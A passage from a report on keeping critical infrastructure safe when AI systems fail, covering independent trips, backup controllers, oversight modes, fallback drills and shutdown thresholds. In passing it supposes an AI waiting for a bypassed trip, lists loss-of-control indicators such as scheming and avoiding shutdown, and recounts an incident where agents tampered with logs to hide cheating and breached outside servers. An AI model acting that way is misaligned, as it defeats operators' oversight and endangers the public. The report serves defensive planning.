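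Before the AI goes live, the utility could run it for some months on the copied data and compare its schedules with what the staff did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests pilots of this kind, in closed environments, to find failures early. Afterwards the utility would review the table every year and whenever it adds a pump, changes vendor or gets a new model.

### Protection that does not rely on the AI

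The limits in the example work even if the AI misreads or ignores a written instruction to keep the pressure down. Industrial plants have long used safety devices that work independently of the control system. In a hard-wired trip, a pressure switch breaks the circuit that feeds the pump motor, and there is no software that anyone could change. A relief valve opens when pressure pushes its spring far enough. More complex plants have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and computers, used only to detect danger and shut equipment down. Sharma and Pursiainen point to a 2024 technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC that applies the same idea to AI, discussing non-AI safety functions around equipment that an AI system controls.

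Some simple arithmetic shows why engineers like independent layers. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an AI system makes one dangerous error in ten years, and that two protective layers stand behind it, each of which fails once in every 100 times it has to act. If the layers fail independently, the number of accidents per year is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or one accident in 100,000 years. Now suppose that in a tenth of cases a shared cause defeats both layers at once. Perhaps both rely on the same gauge or power supply, or the same technician set them wrongly. The accidents from the shared cause alone come to

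0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

a year, or about one in 100 years. The shared cause has made accidents a thousand times more frequent, although each layer looks as reliable as before in a test of that layer alone. A third layer would hardly help if the same cause defeats it too. Cutting the shared failures from one case in ten to one in 100 would help as much as making the AI ten times more reliable, and for most utilities it is probably easier.

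An AI system that can both change the alarm settings and reprogram the safety system is a shared cause of failure, because one bad decision can defeat both protections. In 2017, intruders showed that safety systems can be compromised when they put malware called Triton into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. They could not have reached a pressure switch that had no network connection.

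The arithmetic also holds only if dangerous errors occur at random. An AI system working against its operators might wait until a crew has bypassed a trip for maintenance, and the figure of one failure in 100 would then no longer apply. The utility would do better to rely on layers that such an AI can neither reach nor observe.

### A simple controller in reserve

A trip is a poor safeguard when stopping is dangerous. If the pumps stay off, the city eventually runs out of water, and low pressure can let dirty groundwater in through cracks in the mains. The utility therefore needs a fallback that keeps the pumps running.

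The computer scientist Lui Sha described a suitable design, known as Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It pairs a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can prove is safe with a simpler one that performs less well but that engineers can verify. A simple switch monitors the equipment. It leaves the complex controller in charge until the equipment is about to enter a state from which the simple controller could not recover it, then hands over control. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated new flight controller had a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

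For the water tank, the simple controller could be a short program that starts the pumps one after another when the tank is low and stops them when it is nearly full. Control must switch to this program before the level falls to 1.5 metres, where the fire reserve begins, because starting all three pumps takes ten minutes with the required five-minute gaps. At peak demand the tank could fall another 0.13 metres in that time. If the gauge may be wrong by 0.1 metres, the switch must happen at or above 1.73 metres, which the table rounds up to 1.8. Once all the pumps are running, they deliver 2,100 cubic metres an hour, 500 more than the city uses at its peak, so the level recovers.

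The safe region changes when the equipment does. If one pump is out for repair, the other two deliver only 1,400 cubic metres an hour, and the tank keeps falling by 0.1 metres an hour even with the backup in control. Over a three-hour peak the tank falls another 0.3 metres, so the switch to the backup now has to happen just above 2 metres. If the utility forgets to change the setting, the backup will still pass every test but will fail during the peak on a hot evening.

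Simplex protects only what the switch can measure, so the backup should have its own sensor in case the main gauge sticks. The design also needs a safe region that engineers can calculate. The calculation is easy for one tank, but on a power grid the region depends on thousands of quantities and changes whenever a line goes out of service. An operator may have to limit verified backups to parts of the system and keep staff who can run the rest by hand.

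### Bounded autonomy

Sharma and Pursiainen approach the problem from the side of human oversight. They propose "bounded autonomy", in which an AI system has more or less freedom depending on the complexity of the task, the time available and the harm an error could do. They describe four modes:

- **Fully automated:** the AI acts without routine human involvement, inside fixed safety limits and with a fallback. This suits tasks that are too fast for people, such as balancing electrical loads within milliseconds.
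- **Human on the loop:** the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. This suits steady operation and predictive maintenance.
- **Human in the loop:** the AI cannot act until a person approves. This suits decisions with serious consequences, such as how to reconnect customers after an outage.
- **Human in command:** people set the goals, the safety limits and the rules for escalation, and the AI works only within them. This suits crises and other events that nobody planned for.

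One system may use several modes at once or switch between them. The pump scheduler could run with a person on the loop on normal days. After a main bursts, an engineer would have to approve each schedule. During a drought, managers would decide which districts get water first, and the AI would plan the pumping around those priorities. Sharma and Pursiainen would allow greater autonomy only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time.

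The scheme requires an operator to decide in advance who approves what. Its weakness is that it depends on people paying attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants were less likely to correct mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Running a grid differs from labelling data, but an operator with forty alarms on the screen has even more reason to approve a suggestion without checking it. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a constant stream of AI alerts can overload operators, and that stress and bias make human judgement worse in a crisis, which is when their scheme gives people the most authority. They recommend exercises, simulator training, and systems that show operators only what they need. They base their argument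 on existing literature and did not test the four modes.

The modes also provide the least human oversight in some of the most dangerous cases. Sharma and Pursiainen assign full automation to tasks such as stopping an electrical failure from cascading across a grid, where a mistake could black out a region. Nobody can approve such decisions in time. Sharma and Pursiainen allow full automation only if safety is built into the design, so in the fastest cases the operator has to rely on automatic trips and backup controllers.

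### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes some of these limits legal duties. As Sharma and Pursiainen describe it, the Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one whose failure could endanger health, safety or property. These systems must meet robustness and documentation standards before they go into use. Afterwards, they must be monitored and incidents must be reported. The Act allows full automation, but people must be able to oversee the system. Where relevant, this requires built-in limits that the AI cannot override, and overseers with the training and authority to act.

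An amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). How much of the AI in infrastructure they will cover is also unclear. A utility could argue that its pump scheduler only saves electricity, and that its failure would endanger nobody because trips and a backup controller are behind it. That argument would be fair if the protective layers are independent. If they share a gauge, the scheduler is more dangerous than the utility thinks, and it may not be covered by the rules that would have revealed the danger.

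Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires much less. Its main purpose is to protect the right to own and use computing resources from government restrictions, but one section covers critical infrastructure that an AI system controls in whole or in part. The bill as introduced was closer to what a contingency plan needs. It would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to have a tested fallback for running the facility without the AI. The final text dropped these requirements. It requires a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognized framework, such as the one from NIST, and it lets the operator write that policy after deploying the system. An operator could therefore comply without having any way to disconnect the AI.

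### Narrowing the scope after a failure

California restricted where an AI system could operate in November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. On May 18, Waymo cars had driven into active construction zones, which led to restrictions and corrective measures, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. On November 5, three cars entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit on November 11, calling the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety".

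Waymo emphasized that nobody was hurt and there was no collision at the Route 101 site (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company also stopped freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated its performance. It had offered freeway trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Freeway rides in California had already been halted once in 2026, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

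In the terms of Stix and colleagues, the DMV changed the deployment context. It could act without understanding why the software misread construction zones, and it did so before a worker was hit. It did not restrict the cars on city streets, where they have a strong record. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the American road safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police.

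A regulator that responded to the problems in construction zones by taking Waymo's cars off every road could easily have caused more injuries than it prevented. The cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. If people drove those miles themselves, there would be about three more injury crashes per million miles.

There is much less evidence about the freeway ban. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and its driverless cars did not use them during the IIHS study. This is a large gap, because freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The ban may lead to some deaths if Waymo also drives better than people on freeways, or prevent some if construction zones are a serious weakness. The DMV had good reason to act before it knew the ban's effect on safety, because three cars had ended up in one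 closure after an earlier attempt to fix the same fault.

The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that its corrections work. That may take time, because the order also covers testing on the state's freeways. Waymo will have to gather evidence on closed courses, in simulation or in other states, where it has also stopped its freeway service.

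## Running infrastructure without the AI

When California barred Waymo from its freeways, passengers could still ride with a human driver. Most infrastructure services have no such substitute, so a utility that takes an AI system out of service needs a fallback mode, a way to run the service without the AI, perhaps at reduced quality.

### Five fallback modes

Conventional automation is the least disruptive fallback. A fixed program, such as the backup controller for the water tank, takes over from the AI, and customers may notice nothing. CISA and its partners want every AI-enabled process to have a failsafe that reverts to traditional automation or manual operation. But a company loses the option of conventional automation if it scraps the fixed program to save on maintenance, or if it builds a new plant around the AI and never writes one.

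In manual operation, people decide what the equipment does. Operators can often do this from the control room, where they start a pump with a mouse click. If the control network is down or nobody trusts it, crews have to drive to the pumps and work the switches and valves there. A plan should specify which kind of manual operation it calls for, because one person in a control room can run ten pump stations, while running them on site may take ten crews.

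Reducing service lowers demand to a level that people or simple controllers can handle. A grid company can rotate outages among districts, and a railway can run fewer trains. The plan should state in numbers how much service is enough. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), a guide to cutting vital systems off from other networks, tells operators to identify their critical customers, such as military sites, and to set a delivery target in megawatts or gallons a day.

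Isolation means disconnecting part of a network and continuing to run that part by itself. The same guide gives an example for a fictional electricity transmission company, which isolates itself in five steps as a threat grows:

1. It blocks remote workers from the control systems.
2. It blocks remote access from its own offices.
3. It cuts every link between the control systems and other networks.
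4. It cuts the less important links to other companies' control systems.
5. It isolates the control systems completely.

An AI tool in the cloud would lose contact with the plant at the third step, so a company that cannot manage without the tool cannot fully isolate itself from an ordinary cyberattack either. Isolation can also fail if, for example, the plant gets its clock signal or checks its passwords through the office network. The guide recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing only some of them may miss such dependencies.

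The last mode is to put the equipment in a safe state, where it will not cause harm if left unattended. This usually means stopping the service.

### Where a safe state exists

Operators can usually bring a chemical reactor to a safe state by stopping the feed, keeping the cooling on and venting excess pressure. The plant then makes no product, which costs money, but the reactor can stay like that for days while engineers look for the fault.

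A power grid has no equivalent, because supply has to match demand from second to second. Protective relays can disconnect generators and lines before they burn out, but once everything is disconnected, the resulting blackout stops water pumps, traffic signals and phone networks. Similarly, hospital staff can turn ambulances away and postpone surgery, but they cannot pause care for patients already on ventilators.

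A safe state for one machine can also disrupt the system around it. On August 9, 2019, the frequency of the British grid fell after a lightning strike. Dozens of trains around London shut down to protect their electronics, blocking the railway on a Friday evening. Many could not move again until a technician arrived.

### The timing condition

A fallback works only if people or machines can complete it before the process becomes dangerous:

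time to notice + time to decide + time to hand over < time the process stays safe uncontrolled

The handover ends when the process is back under control, which may be long after someone presses the button to start it. An operator should use pessimistic estimates of both the handover time and the time the process can safely go without control. For example, the first could assume a slow night shift and the second peak demand.

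**Grid frequency** leaves seconds. When a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down, and the frequency falls at a rate of

rate = f × P / (2 × E)

where f is the normal frequency, P is the missing power and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines. Suppose that a 50-hertz grid with 200 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy loses 1 gigawatt. The frequency falls by 50 × 1 / 400 = 0.125 hertz a second. Britain starts to disconnect customers automatically at 48.8 hertz, and if nothing else responded, the grid would reach that level in about ten seconds.

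In the 2019 incident, automatic reserves slowed the fall in frequency. According to the technical report by National Grid ESO, which ran the British system at the time, the frequency reached 48.8 hertz 76 seconds after the lightning strike. Relays then cut off about 1.1 million customers, and the frequency was back to normal within four minutes. Nobody could have diagnosed and replaced a faulty AI in 76 seconds, so if an AI system controls frequency, its fallback has to be conventional automation that is already running. People can still take over slower work, such as scheduling generators for the next day.

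When a chemical process fails, operators may have only minutes to respond. In 2007 a reactor at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, lost its cooling while making a gasoline additive. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the operator reported the problem at 1:23 p.m. and that the reactor exploded at 1:33, killing four people. The ingredients were already in the reactor, so stopping the feed would not have helped, and the plant had no backup cooling.

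Ten minutes is long enough to take a prepared step, such as opening an emergency cooling valve, but not to learn what the process has been doing. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has left a reactor to an AI all night needs that time too. So a plant like this needs an automatic trip that is independent of the AI, and people can take over once the reactor is stable.

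A water system with storage gives staff hours to switch to manual control. *Recommended Standards for Water Works*, a set of design rules from a group of US states and a Canadian province, calls for storage equal to an average day's consumption in systems that do not provide water for fires. In January 2024, hackers made a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflow for 30 to 45 minutes before staff took the hacked controls offline and ran the system by hand. The town did not lose water service.

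The utility with three pumps can calculate whether it has time to restart them by hand. Suppose its AI stops all the pumps at the evening peak and the backup controller also fails. Staff take 10 minutes to notice and 15 to decide what to do, and a crew needs 45 minutes to drive to the pumps and 20 to start them by hand, for a total of 90 minutes. A tank at 4 metres takes about three hours to fall to the fire reserve at 1.5 metres, so the crew would finish with about 90 minutes to spare.

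But the utility also lets the AI run the tank down to 2.5 metres. From there, at 0.8 metres an hour, the level reaches the reserve in 75 minutes, and the crew is 15 minutes late. The crew needs 90 minutes, so the tank must start at 1.5 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.7 metres, or 2.8 with an allowance for gauge error. The utility could raise the AI's lower limit to that level before each peak, or keep a crew closer to the pumps. At night the level would fall by only 0.2 metres an hour, so starting at 2.5 metres would give the crew five hours.

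### Whether people can still take over

The timing condition assumes that people know what to do when they take over. Bainbridge doubted this long before modern AI. She argued that designers automate the tasks they can and leave people with the rest, including rescuing the process when the automation fails. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one after years of watching a screen. A process that needs rescuing is also probably behaving strangely, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

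Bainbridge also noted that the operators of her day had learned their skills by running plants by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience. Her last irony was that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because operators rarely get to practise.

Air France Flight 447 fits her description. Over the Atlantic in 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly, but the pilots put it into a stall they never recognised. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

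Pilots lose some skills faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. Their hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally does for them, such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

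Some evidence suggests that skills can fade quickly after AI is introduced. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI at four Polish clinics before and after they introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The doctors were experienced, which makes the fall more worrying. But the study was observational, and a change in the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall.

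AI can also keep new staff from learning a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors.

None of these studies took place in a control room that had lost its AI. The studies of pilots and programmers suggest that a crew will probably remember how to start a pump but may struggle to work out that a gauge is wrong or which pump to start first. Many plants rely on a few veterans for this kind of knowledge. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey of 696 industrial security practitioners by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company. In the survey, 68% said that losing one or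 two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk.

### Restoring Ukraine's grid by hand

Ukrainian power companies used manual operation to restore power after a cyberattack on December 23, 2015. Hackers had taken over the control screens of three regional companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) describes how the attackers also wiped computers and damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the companies could not simply close the breakers again from the control room.

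They sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and power returned within one to six hours. Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2016 that the control centres were still not fully working more than two months later, so workers were still operating breakers by hand.

The Ukrainian companies had breakers that could be operated by hand and staff who knew how to operate them. Zetter noted that many US grid systems are more automated and have no manual backup. A utility that replaces its old switchgear should therefore check whether staff can still operate the new equipment by hand.

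### The CrowdStrike outage

A fallback is useless if it fails along with the system it replaces. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed could not download the correction. Technicians had to restart many of them one at a time, and some of the computers needed recovery keys that their owners had stored on other crashed machines.

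Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling software could not catch up with the backlog. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals whose networks they could scan. CrowdStrike disputed their method. Many hospitals went back to paper records, which worked because they did not depend on Windows computers.

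Even if no AI system escapes control, one bad update from an AI vendor could cause both the AI system and its backup controller to fail if both download updates from that vendor. Recovery time also depends on the number of technicians. Ten technicians who each need 15 minutes per machine can restore 40 machines an hour, so 2,000 machines would take them 50 hours without a break.

### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

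On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for help at once that some waited a long time for an answer, and stationary cars added to the traffic jams. The company suspended its service that evening.

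Stopping when uncertain is safe for a self-driving car alone on a quiet street, but a car that stops in a busy junction during a blackout may block a fire engine. Waymo's human fallback was presumably adequate on ordinary days, when few cars need help at the same time. If 20 workers each need 30 seconds per request, for example, they can answer 40 requests a minute. If 200 cars need help at once, the last one waits five minutes. The time it takes to hand over to a person therefore depends on how many systems fail together, which a test with one car would not reveal. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, which reduces their need for human help.

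### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 model worldwide because it could not cleanly separate American users from foreign ones, according to Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026). Customers lost the models for 19 days, although they were not at fault and nothing had malfunctioned.

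There is very little public evidence of how organizations coped with this sudden loss of AI. The clearest reaction came from the British government. The Cabinet Office ordered an urgent review of what would happen if Britain lost access to frontier models, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Lumenova AI, which sells AI governance software. The review covers the cost to firms of waiting weeks for a new model, and the danger that foreign users could exploit weaknesses in British systems before anyone fixes them. As described, it does not cover whether a hospital or a water company could keep running.

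The lack of reported blackouts or water failures is only weak evidence that infrastructure is ready to run without AI. Language models in infrastructure mostly do office work and give advice, and many customers could probably switch to an older model or a competitor's. An operator whose AI agents controlled equipment would have faced a much harder test.

Switching to another AI is also a poor plan for a loss of control. A new model may interpret the same instructions differently, and a government worried about one model may restrict several at once. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) lists bills before the US Congress on stopping dangerous AI, including the AI Kill Switch Act and the AI Emergency Button Act. If such a law passes, operators will have to prepare for the government to switch off their AI, possibly during an emergency when they need it most.

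### How long a fallback must last

A fallback also has to last until the operator can repair or replace the AI. The SANS Institute asked practitioners whether their critical operations could run safely in manual mode, without a central control system, for more than 48 hours. Only 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know.

Two days is short compared with some real outages. Hinton reports that 31% of the ransomware incidents in the survey took the facility or system down for eight to 30 days, and another 11% for one to three months. The survey's recovery estimates may also be optimistic. Hinton cites a finding by the data-backup company Cohesity that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned.

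Long outages are hard mainly because staff need rest. Suppose running a water network by hand takes 20 people at a time. For two days, 40 people can alternate in 12-hour shifts. A week has 168 hours, so keeping everyone to 42 hours a week takes four teams, or 80 people. A utility that cut its workforce to 50 after automating could run the network by hand for a weekend, but it couldn't keep that up for a month.

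Senior managers are much more confident than practitioners. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* that every security leader who answered a separate SANS survey expected operations to continue if the company's office systems were fully compromised. About 38% expected to continue indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62% expected to manage for a time on manual controls. The comparison is imperfect because SANS asked the two groups different questions and did not disclose how many leaders replied. The survey's seven sponsors also include several vendors of monitoring tools for industrial networks. These limitations do not easily account for the 40% of practitioners who did not know.

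Running a plant in manual mode is a harder problem than most AI users face, because a plant that loses its AI but keeps its central control system still has screens, alarms and automatic controllers. The survey is more relevant if the operator also has to isolate the plant, or if the AI has become part of the central control system.

Operators' dependence on vendors lasts even longer. If their main automation vendor disappeared tomorrow, 10% of respondents could operate indefinitely, while 58% would have to shut down within a year. Changing vendors would take 42% of them one to three years and another 28% three to five years. An operator that buys its AI and its conventional controllers from one company could lose support for both at once.

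### What CISA recommends

CISA and its partners address several of these problems in their guidance on AI in operational technology. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". To maintain skills, they recommend training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses. This is good advice given the pilot study, because the checks give staff practice in noticing when an instrument is wrong.

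They also want operators to ask, before signing a contract, whether the vendor's product can run on site without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud, and to specify in the contract when the operator may switch AI features off. Without such a clause, a utility might be unable to disable the AI in a controller without losing the controller too.

CISA announced its CI Fortify programme on May 5, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). CISA (2026) published the isolation guide with its Australian counterpart and other partners on July 28. Under the programme, operators should assume that phone networks, the internet and vendors may be unreliable, and that attackers may already have some access to their control networks, TechInformed reports. They should also prepare and rehearse replacing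 components and moving to manual operation in case isolation fails, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*.

CI Fortify is about cyberattacks, but its assumptions also fit a loss of control over AI quite well. To the plant's operators, an AI agent that has spread through the office network is an intruder there. But CI Fortify is also voluntary, and the AI guidance does not specify how fast staff must be able to take over or how long they must manage without the AI.

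### Proving the fallback by drill

Jason Christopher, who wrote the SANS report, argues for drills because "an untested assumption is not a capability." But only 29% of respondents test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. According to Zorz, leaders said their exercises require office IT security staff to attend in 83% of cases, but plant managers and frontline operators in only 58%. The SANS Institute reports that 56% of organizations in its 2023 survey had an exercised, documented plan for reduced or manual operation. The questions differed, so the two surveys do not show a decline.

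Under one proposal, a chemical plant could use AI only if it demonstrated that it can run for 72 hours without the AI and stay within agreed limits. The plant would set a target for regaining stable manual control, such as 30 minutes, and measure how long its staff take. It would also track how many errors staff make without the AI and what share of staff have taken part in a drill. Certain events would automatically trigger a switch to running without the AI, such as corrupted sensor data, unstable control actions or pressure close to the trip point.

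The proposal includes an imagined exercise in which staff switch off the AI that has helped run a distillation column for three years. They lose the dashboard that summarised the column's limits, and the screen fills with alarms that the AI used to filter. A junior operator realises they have never run the column without the AI. The team expects to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes but takes considerably longer. Because the exercise is imagined, it does not show how real plants would perform, but a plant could run it in an afternoon to find out.

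The 72-hour figure is easy to remember but somewhat arbitrary. A plant that can shut down safely may not need three days of manual operation. But a water company has to keep supplying water for as long as its AI is unavailable, and the 19-day withdrawal of Anthropic's models suggests that this could be weeks. It would be better to base the figure on how long the operator would need to replace its AI.

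The utility with three pumps could set itself the following tests, and let the AI control the pumps only after passing all of them:

| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the AI without warning at the evening peak | The backup controller keeps the tank above 1.5 metres |
| Start all three pumps by hand with the control network off | The crew finishes within 90 minutes of the first alarm |
| Run the system without the AI through weekdays, a weekend and a night shift | The hospital and fire brigade keep their full supply |
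| Feed the control room a false tank reading in a simulator | Staff find the error before the simulated tank reaches the fire reserve |

The last test covers the kind of thinking that the pilots found hardest. Running the tests before installing the AI also gives the utility a baseline for checking later whether its staff have become slower. The utility should repeat the tests after any large change in staff or equipment.

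Regular practice need not cost much. Suppose the utility has 12 operators, and each works one shift without the AI every three months. That makes 48 shifts a year out of 1,095, or about 4.4%. If the AI saves $200,000 a year in electricity, the drills cost roughly $9,000 in lost savings, plus some extra staff time. Drills also carry some risk, because a mistake during a live exercise could interrupt the supply. The utility can start in a simulator or on a mild spring day, but it should eventually practise at a real summer peak, when the margin is smallest.

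Official bodies do not generally require drills of this kind as a condition of using AI in infrastructure. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends drills for incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions, but mainly for organizations that train or evaluate the most capable agents. Among operators that test at least annually and have made control systems a full part of their continuity plans, 46% expect to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These figures are the respondents' own estimates, and the gap may exist because better-run companies drill more.

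## Deciding that control has been lost, and who may act

Staff who have practised running the pumps by hand still need someone to tell them to start. That person must judge, usually on incomplete evidence, whether the AI is out of control, and needs the authority to act on that judgement.

### Detection depends on developers

A RAND study by Somani and colleagues found no agreed threshold for an emergency response. It also found that researchers disagree about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, how safeguards affect those capabilities, and which warning signs are best. Developers do most of the detection themselves, by testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards, with limited checking by independent evaluators. A model may behave differently in a test than in use. If it is open source, other people can run and modify it with nobody monitoring them.

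The Hugging Face incident, a year after the study, shows that a developer can have evidence of an emergency and still miss it. One OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet use weeks before the company's security alert.

Somani and colleagues want developers to write escalation protocols and test them in regular exercises. They ask governments to consider mandatory reporting of AI risks and incidents, and to set up disclosure channels and whistleblower protection for developers' employees. This advice is sensible, but it leaves others to set the threshold. For a sealed test environment, a useful rule could be as simple as requiring anyone who sees a model reach the internet to tell the security team within an hour.

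### Warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts first list indicators, which are behaviours that would signal a coming loss of control, and then look for documented cases of them. The institute, an American think tank, proposes seven indicators:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that people did not intend
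- manipulating people
- deceiving people
- acting to avoid shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without authorization
- pursuing a wrong goal that happened to work in training
- gradually drifting away from intended behaviour

It then grades the evidence:

- **Level 0:** AI systems operate normally and nobody has observed an indicator.
- **Level 1:** Indicators appear only in research or controlled tests.
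- **Level 2:** Isolated incidents occur in real use, or several research findings point to the same indicator.
- **Level 3:** Several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern.
- **Level 4:** Incidents are widespread. Other signs are three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.
- **Level 5:** Control mechanisms have broken down, corrections do not work, and there are few ways to contain large-scale harm.

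The scale gives engineers and executives a common vocabulary, but the Hugging Face incident is hard to place on it. The incident began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1. But the agents acquired resources without authorization, tampered with logs to hide their cheating and broke into another company's live servers, which fits much of Level 4. The institute wrote its levels as if tests were separate from real use, but a model that escapes from a test can affect real systems.

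An operator would also have to decide what to do at each level. A water utility might require a person to approve every pump schedule once the industry reaches Level 3, and disconnect its AI at Level 4 if the incidents involve the same model. It would still need a rule for alarms in its own plant, which could occur at any level.

### When to act on an uncertain alarm

Suppose that shutting down an AI system costs C, whether or not the alarm is real, and prevents a loss L if the alarm is real. If p is the probability that it is real, the shutdown prevents an expected loss of p × L. It is worth the cost when

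p > C / L

Suppose a shutdown costs $200 million and could prevent a loss of $5 billion. The threshold is 200 / 5,000, or 4%, so the operator should shut the system down even if the alarm is probably false. If a good fallback cuts the cost of a shutdown to $20 million, the threshold falls to 0.4%.

The probability that an alarm is real depends on how rare loss of control is, as well as on how good the monitor is. Suppose the AI goes out of control on one day in 10,000, and the monitor catches 95% of these cases but raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. Over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the monitor would raise roughly 100 false alarms and probably one real one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is a little under 1%.

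Only the operator with the good fallback should act on such an alarm. Responding to all 101 alarms would cost that operator about $2 billion, at $20 million each, and prevent an expected loss of $4.75 billion. For the operator without a good fallback, each response would cost $200 million, and the total of about $20 billion would far exceed the loss the responses could prevent.

A second check would help both of them. If it confirms 95% of real alarms and only 5% of false ones, an alarm that passes both checks has about a 15% chance of being real. This holds only if the checks are independent, so a second monitor that reads the same falsified log as the first would add little.

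### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that operators must shut down immediately or not at all, but they can often wait and investigate. Suppose engineers could find out within an hour whether the alarm is real, but a real loss of control would do $500 million of damage in that hour. Shutting down at once costs $200 million. Waiting costs nothing if the alarm is false and $700 million if it is real, because the operator suffers the damage and then pays for the shutdown. Waiting is therefore better unless the probability that the alarm is real exceeds 200 / 700, or about 29%. With the $20 million fallback, the threshold is about 4%. But if the whole $5 billion would be lost within the hour, the operator gains nothing by waiting and the original thresholds apply.

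It also assumes that one party bears the costs of both the shutdown and the damage. A company that would pay for the whole $200 million shutdown but only $1 billion of the damage has a threshold of 20%, five times the right one for society. An official who pays nothing for a shutdown but would be blamed for a disaster is biased toward shutting down too readily.

Some losses are hard to put in dollars. Shutting down an AI that a hospital depends on can kill people, so the calculation may need to include deaths from a shutdown as well as deaths from leaving the AI running. Staff also learn to ignore a monitor that often raises false alarms. An attacker who knows the threshold could trigger alarms to make the operator switch off a working system.

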